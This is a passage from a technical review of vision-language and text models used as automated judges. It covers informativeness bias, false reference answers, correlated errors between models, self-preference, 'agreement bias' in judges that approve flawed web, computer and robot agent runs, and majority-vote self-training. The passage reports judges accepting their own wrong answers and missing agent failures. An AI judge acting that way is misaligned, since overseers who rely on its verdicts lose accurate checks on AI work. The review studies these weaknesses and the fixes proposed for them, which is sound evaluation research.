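In a second failure, a boy is holding an oval object, and the question is what fills it. Candidate A identifies it as a balloon filled with a light gas. Candidate B explains at length why the object must be a balloon, mentioning its string, reflective surface and the way it floats, but never identifies what is inside. GPT-4o wrote in its reference that the balloon contains gas, probably helium, but still chose B, giving the reason that B "offers a more detailed description".

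Zou and colleagues conclude that a reference alone cannot eliminate informativeness bias. The form of this reference may have contributed to the bias here. The reference also mentions the string and the floating, so B matches it on several points and misses only the one that the user asked about. A merged reference doesn't mark which of its details answers the question. The judge's own answer would probably have made that detail clearer, because the judge writes it only to answer the question.

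One possible remedy is for the judge to use its own answer to settle what the user asked and the corrected candidates to check the other details. This would take a third call for a single pair, and Zou and colleagues did not test it.

### How good are the references?

To check the references, Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score their correctness and that of the original candidates. The average scores were:

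| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| First candidate | 3.10 |
| Second candidate | 3.21 |
| Reference by LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3.74 |
| Reference by Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.38 |

Even the weak judge's references scored higher than the candidates, which Zou and colleagues take as evidence that the models correct many errors. But GPT-5, which gave the scores, is also a vision-language judge, and apparently it too worked without a reference. It may have favored the merged texts for being fuller and more polished.

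When grading with minimal reasoning, GPT-5.4, a later model, rejected only 35% of wrong answers without explanations on the main questions of Cai and colleagues, but 86% on their simpler photographs. GPT-5's scores could likewise be much less dependable for hard pictures than for easy ones.

An average score is also a poor measure of whether the judge corrects the errors that decide a comparison. A judge could fix several minor mistakes and leave the one that makes a candidate wrong. It would be more informative to have people check the references written for misleading pairs and count how often they still contain the decisive false claim. This would also show how many of GPT-4o's remaining errors come from bad references and how many from ignoring good ones.

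### The corrected labels

The accuracy figures depend on benchmark labels that Zou and colleagues revised themselves. They scored every method against the same labels, so the revision would distort the comparison only if it favored BIRCH's verdicts. The researchers could have introduced this bias unintentionally, because they were looking for answers that conflict with the image, much as BIRCH does.

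They don't report how many labels they changed. GPT-4o got about 720 more pairs right with BIRCH on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Where the two methods disagree, changing one label makes one method's verdict wrong and the other's right, which shifts the difference by two. To account for the whole gain, at least 360 changed labels, or nearly 5% of the benchmark, would have had to favor BIRCH. That seems unlikely for a correction of clear errors.

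The smaller gains on VL-RewardBench are less certain. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, 16 labels would be enough to account for the gain. Results on the original labels would show how much the revision matters, but Zou and colleagues report results only on the revised labels.

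## When the reference is wrong

A false reference does harm only if the judge follows it. The judge might instead detect that the reference conflicts with the picture or with its prior knowledge, and ignore it. Two studies from 2026 tested this on text-only questions, and their results at first seem to disagree. Judges in one study often did not follow a false reference, while those in the other marked down correct answers to match it.

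### Swapped references

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from MM-JudgeBias) tested 13 text-only judges with deliberately false references. It used factual questions from four datasets, each with two candidate answers written for the test, one matching the true reference and one matching a false one.

The false references came from two kinds of swap. A random swap uses an answer of the same type from another question, so the number of University of California campuses becomes 126 instead of 10. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, for example that Iceland is made up of glaciers rather than volcanoes. A false reference was kept only if it contradicted what the judges believed.

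The judges had to say whether each candidate was correct according to the reference. A verdict therefore counts as accurate if it follows the reference, even when the reference is false. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two of the judges lost when a false reference replaced the true one.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, random swap | GPT-4o, plausible swap | GPT-5, random swap | GPT-5, plausible swap |
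|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| SciQ | 48.7 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| PopQA | 27.1 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Lee and colleagues treat a large loss as a failure, because a grader should use the answer key it receives. For a developer who worries about wrong references, a small loss is the worrying result. GPT-5 lost almost nothing because it nearly always graded as the false reference implied.

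However, GPT-4o's losses don't mean that it judged by the true answer. The next table shows the results, in percentages, for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions, split by which candidate answer the judge saw with the false reference.

| Judge | Rejects the true answer | Accepts the answer that matches the false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 14.0 |
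| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1 | 47.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 24.0 | 92.7 |

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, both the true one, which contradicted the reference, and the false one, which contradicted its own knowledge. It behaved as if a candidate had to satisfy both standards, not as if it were guessing, although its accuracy was about 50%. Qwen-2.5-72B usually accepted the true answer despite the reference. The small reasoning model accepted both answers most of the time.

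The strength of the judge's belief seems to matter. Judges lost more accuracy when the false reference named a famous person than an obscure one. They lost less on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have firmly memorised.

Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference cut its loss on SciQ with random swaps only from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2, because it used the extra text to dispute the reference. In one case, the false reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The candidate answer matched the reference, but GPT-4o rejected the answer on the grounds that the enemy is Shere Khan.

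### Physics answers and false solutions

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. Each model marked every answer without a solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by mechanically altering the correct ones, for example by changing a sign, doubling the main number or multiplying it by ten.

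The table gives the average distance between the model's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Average mark of the five | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

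For every judge, a false solution was much worse than no solution. On average, a correct solution reduced the error by 0.044, while a false one increased it by 0.189. If these questions are typical, a set of solutions would have to be right more than about 81% of the time to be worth using. Averaging the five judges' marks gave little protection because they had all read the same false solution.

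The damage is clearest on the 652 answers that people gave full marks. The judges withheld between 4% and 12% of the marks when they had the correct solution or none, but between 29% and 60% when they had a false one. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer.

The judges still didn't follow the false solutions completely, or they would have withheld nearly all the marks from correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues also report that the judges continued to rank better answers above worse ones, though they overstate this in their abstract by calling the ranking intact. The rank correlation between GPT-5.2's marks and the human marks fell from 0.803 without a solution to 0.640 with a false one. For the averaged marks, it fell less, from 0.849 to 0.772.

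Ordinary gaps in a dataset have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues found 26 short answers that counted as wrong under the dataset's references but that human annotators judged factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement between the two studies disappears when the same kinds of candidate are compared. A correct physics answer marked against a false solution corresponds to the true answer in the swapped-reference test, which GPT-4o rejected between 85.5% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the dataset and the type of swap. In both studies, a false reference led judges to reject correct work. GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy on candidates that repeated the false reference, and the physics study didn't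 set out to include such candidates.

The remaining differences probably come from several sources:

- The random swaps were often absurd, while a physics solution with a doubled number looks normal.
- A judge can recall who Mowgli's enemy is, but it has to calculate a force. Yeadon and colleagues asked for the mark alone, without written reasoning, which left little room to do so.
- Their prompt told the judge to compare the answer with the solution and to be strict. It allowed credit for a different method only if that method was clearly correct.
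- The physics judges were newer. GPT-5 followed false references far more closely than GPT-4o did, and GPT-5.2 had one of the largest errors with false solutions.

The published results are not enough to separate any of this. That would require a test that gives the same judges both kinds of question under one prompt.

### When the false answer is the judge's own

A reference written by the judge differs from all of these because it matches the answer the judge would give without a reference. Lee and colleagues tested a version of this case. They asked each judge the questions directly, kept those where its answer differed from the dataset's, and used the judge's answer as the false reference. On NQ-Open, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, and the judges followed their own answers about as reliably as they normally followed true references.

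Some of those answers may not have been wrong. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, the dataset gives "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism", which many people would accept. But the result is about whether the judge follows the reference, so it holds whether or not the dataset is right.

A judge will probably tend to follow its own wrong answer about a picture as well, though this is an inference, because both tests of false references used text questions. A vision-language judge has one extra chance to catch the mistake, since it receives the image again in the second call, perhaps with a candidate answer that mentions the right detail. But if it misread the image the first time, it may well do so again.

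### How much can a wrong own answer cost?

A simple model shows what this does to pairwise judging. It is an illustration and isn't fitted to any data. Suppose exactly one of the two candidates is right. As in the earlier model of copying, *p* is the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and *m* is the probability that a wrong own answer matches the wrong candidate. The judge picks whichever candidate matches its own answer and guesses if neither does. Then

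$$\mathrm{Acc} = p + \frac{(1-p)(1-m)}{2}$$

| Share of own answers that are right | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.6 | *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| *p* = 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Suppose a judge answers 70% of questions correctly and picks the right candidate 75% of the time without a reference. If its wrong answers never match the wrong candidate, using its own answer as the reference raises its accuracy in picking candidates by 10 percentage points. The gain shrinks to one point if they match 60% of the time, and if they always match, the reference lowers accuracy by 5 points.

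More generally, if *a* is the accuracy without a reference, the own answer helps when

$$p > \frac{2a - 1 + m}{1 + m}$$

With *a* at 0.75, the method helps only if the judge answers more than 50% of questions correctly when *m* is 0, more than about 69% when *m* is 0.6, and more than 75% when *m* is 1. When *m* is 1, the judge must be better at answering than it already is at judging.

The model assumes that the judge always uses a correct reference properly, but Zou and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o ignored one. It also assumes, pessimistically, that the judge never recovers from a wrong reference that matches the wrong candidate. And when the reference fits neither answer, a judge with a strong informativeness bias would tend to pick the more detailed one instead of guessing evenly.

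### How often models share a mistake

The value of *m* depends on who wrote the candidates. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured something very close to *m* in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For every pair of models in two public collections of text-only multiple-choice results, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

Across 71 models in the HELM collection, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks. These results give some support to the 0.6 in the table above, though free-form answers about images can be wrong in many more ways, which could lower the figure.

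Having another company's model write the reference would be of limited help. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Very closely related models share even more. When Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and the text model Llama-3.1-70B were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

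Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading all the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken.

This can hide large differences between models. Suppose the judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A weak model gets 50 of those 70 right and misses all of the other 30, repeating the judge's mistake on 18. A strong model gets all 70 right and 20 of the other 30, and repeats the judge's mistake on 6 of its 10 errors. The judge would score the weak model at 68 and the strong one at 76, but their true scores are 50 and 90. The example assumes that the same questions are difficult for all the models, which makes the distortion larger than it would usually be.

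### Checking its own answers

The most direct test of a shared mistake is to have a model judge its own answers. Earlier work found that vision-language judges approve too much. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied judges that watch an AI agent browse the web, use a computer or control a robot arm, then decide whether it completed its task. They call the tendency to approve flawed behavior "agreement bias". In some settings, the judges caught only half of the failures.

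The bias also appeared when a different model had controlled the agent, so it isn't only a model's preference for its own work. Andrade and colleagues reduced it with self-grounded verification. The judge first sees the task and the opening screenshot and writes down what success would involve. It then judges the agent's actions with that text in the prompt. This improved failure detection by up to 25 points and accuracy by up to 14.

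The method resembles an own-answer reference, but the judge writes down what to look for instead of committing to one answer. That difference mattered for medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six small open models answer questions from five medical datasets and then judge their own answers in a fresh call. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the six models favored their own mistakes by having each one judge every wrong answer from the whole group, without saying which model wrote it. Each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for a judge's own errors.

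Jin and colleagues then had the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. Of 1,503 answers that had been wrong, the second attempt was right in 125 (8%). In 76% it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it, and in the remaining 16% it made a different error or left the matter unresolved. Some of this repetition may have occurred because the researchers turned off random sampling for some calls, which makes a model more likely to repeat itself.

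These figures show that *p* varies between pairs, whereas the simple model above treats it as constant. A judge that answers 70% of all questions correctly will do far worse on the questions where it has already produced a wrong candidate. Here its chance of being right on those questions was 8%.

Jin and colleagues compared several ways of checking an answer. The rates below are calculated from their averages over the six models and five datasets. The last column, *d′*, again measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones.

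| Method | Correct rejection rate | Incorrect rejection rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 27.1% | 16.0% | 0.38 |
| Own answer, written with the candidate hidden | 10.4% | 5.2% | 0.36 |
| Self-grounded verification | 41.1% | 25.6% | 0.43 |
| MirageCheck | 60.5% | 38.0% | 0.57 |

When the judge used its own new answer as the reference, it accepted almost 90% of its wrong answers. Hiding the candidate answer prevents copying, but it can't help when the judge independently reaches the same wrong answer, which then appears to confirm the candidate.

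MirageCheck, the method Jin and colleagues propose, also starts with a second answer and uses it to work out what to check. If the two answers disagree about where a finding is, for instance, the model writes a neutral question about its location. A fresh call answers that question from the image without access to either answer, and a last call decides which answer the observation supports.

Much of MirageCheck's benefit comes from being stricter, since it can only withdraw approvals. It rejected 38% of the right answers. But discriminability also rose, from 0.38 to 0.57, so the extra rejections weren't random.

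Errors in the verdicts matter more when a model uses them to revise its answers. Over five rounds of judging and revising with ordinary self-judging, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck it stayed nearly level, at 41.3%, so better checking prevented the decline but didn't meaningfully improve accuracy.

In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on questions about medical images than on general ones. A reference written by the judge should do less harm when a different developer's model wrote the candidate answers. But a developer who uses one model to write the answers, the reference and the verdict is in the situation Jin and colleagues tested.

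### Self-preference in judging captions

Larger models favor their own work too. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) had 12 vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each caption 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without.

A model might give its own captions high scores because they are good. Koyama and colleagues therefore put the judges' average scores on a common scale, so that generous and harsh judges are comparable. They then measured how many standard deviations a model's score for its own captions lies above the average judge's score for the same captions, where zero means no self-preference.

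All 12 models scored above zero in both settings. These are some of the results:

| Model | With human references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |

Even independent references written by people didn't remove self-preference. They lowered measured self-preference for some models and raised it for others. The increases are hard to interpret because the measure depends on how much the 12 judges disagree. If references brought the other judges' scores closer together, a model's lead over them would equal more standard deviations even if it were no larger in points.

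A judge can share the misreading in a caption it scores. In one caption, Gemini described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who isn't in the photograph. Most of the other judges scored this caption lower than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks, above its average of 0.761 for its own captions. If Gemini had written a reference for that photograph, it could easily have included the beehives.

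Koyama and colleagues studied only captions, and self-preference may be weaker for questions with one short answer. Combining judges reduced self-preference from 1.08 for GPT-4o alone to 0.15 for a weighted mix of five models, which agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did. Writing references with several different models might also help, though the errors that models share limit how much it could help.

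### Taking a majority vote

It takes less effort to ask one model the same question many times and trust its most common answer. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge this way, using the majority answer as a label in the training data. The finished judge doesn't see a reference. (*Do Before You Judge*, covered earlier, is by a different Lin.)

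The model was Llama-3.2-11B, a fairly small vision-language model. For questions with short answers, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers each question 16 times. The researchers keep the question only if at least five answers are identical.
2. They label the most common answer as the better one and pair it with a different answer picked at random.
3. The model judges the pair in both orders. They keep its written judgments only if it picks the majority answer both times.
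4. They train the model on those judgments and repeat the process with the improved judge.

Captions and other long answers are never identical, so the model instead inserts errors into one of its own responses, and the altered version counts as worse.

After four rounds, average accuracy rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench and from 49.9% to 53.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. Majority voting can explain only part of these gains. The largest gains on VL-RewardBench were on general requests and hallucination, where the altered responses probably mattered more. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose from 54.9% to 59.6%, or about 15 more correct judgments out of 318. Accuracy on visual question answering in Multimodal RewardBench rose from 56.5% to 68.9%.

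More surprisingly, majority labels worked better than correct ones. When Lin and colleagues chose the better answer using the dataset's answer key, the judge was on average 8.6% less accurate on reasoning and 9.5% less accurate on visual question answering. This was partly because the model agreed with its own majority more often than with the key, so more judgments were left after the third step. With equal amounts of data, the gap shrank but didn't close. The researchers suspect that picking the correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and they give an example where the judge chose correctly for reasons of style and missed a factual error.

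This doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the majority answer may be wrong, especially where the model performs poorly, but they don't report how often it was wrong. When it is, the third step discards the judgments that favor a correct alternative and keeps those that favor the wrong answer.

Voting removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but it reinforces a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Suppose a model has only two answers to a question and gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of 16 attempts will be right about 79% of the time, counting half of the ties as right. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 21% of the time.

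The requirement of five identical answers doesn't solve this. It removes questions on which the answers are scattered, but a wrong answer still passes if it appears in only five of the 16 attempts. If the model misreads the picture in the same way every time, all 16 attempts can agree on the wrong answer. Agreement bias causes a similar problem for votes on verdicts. Andrade and colleagues found that majority voting among a judge's own verdicts was less effective because the verdicts already leaned towards approval.
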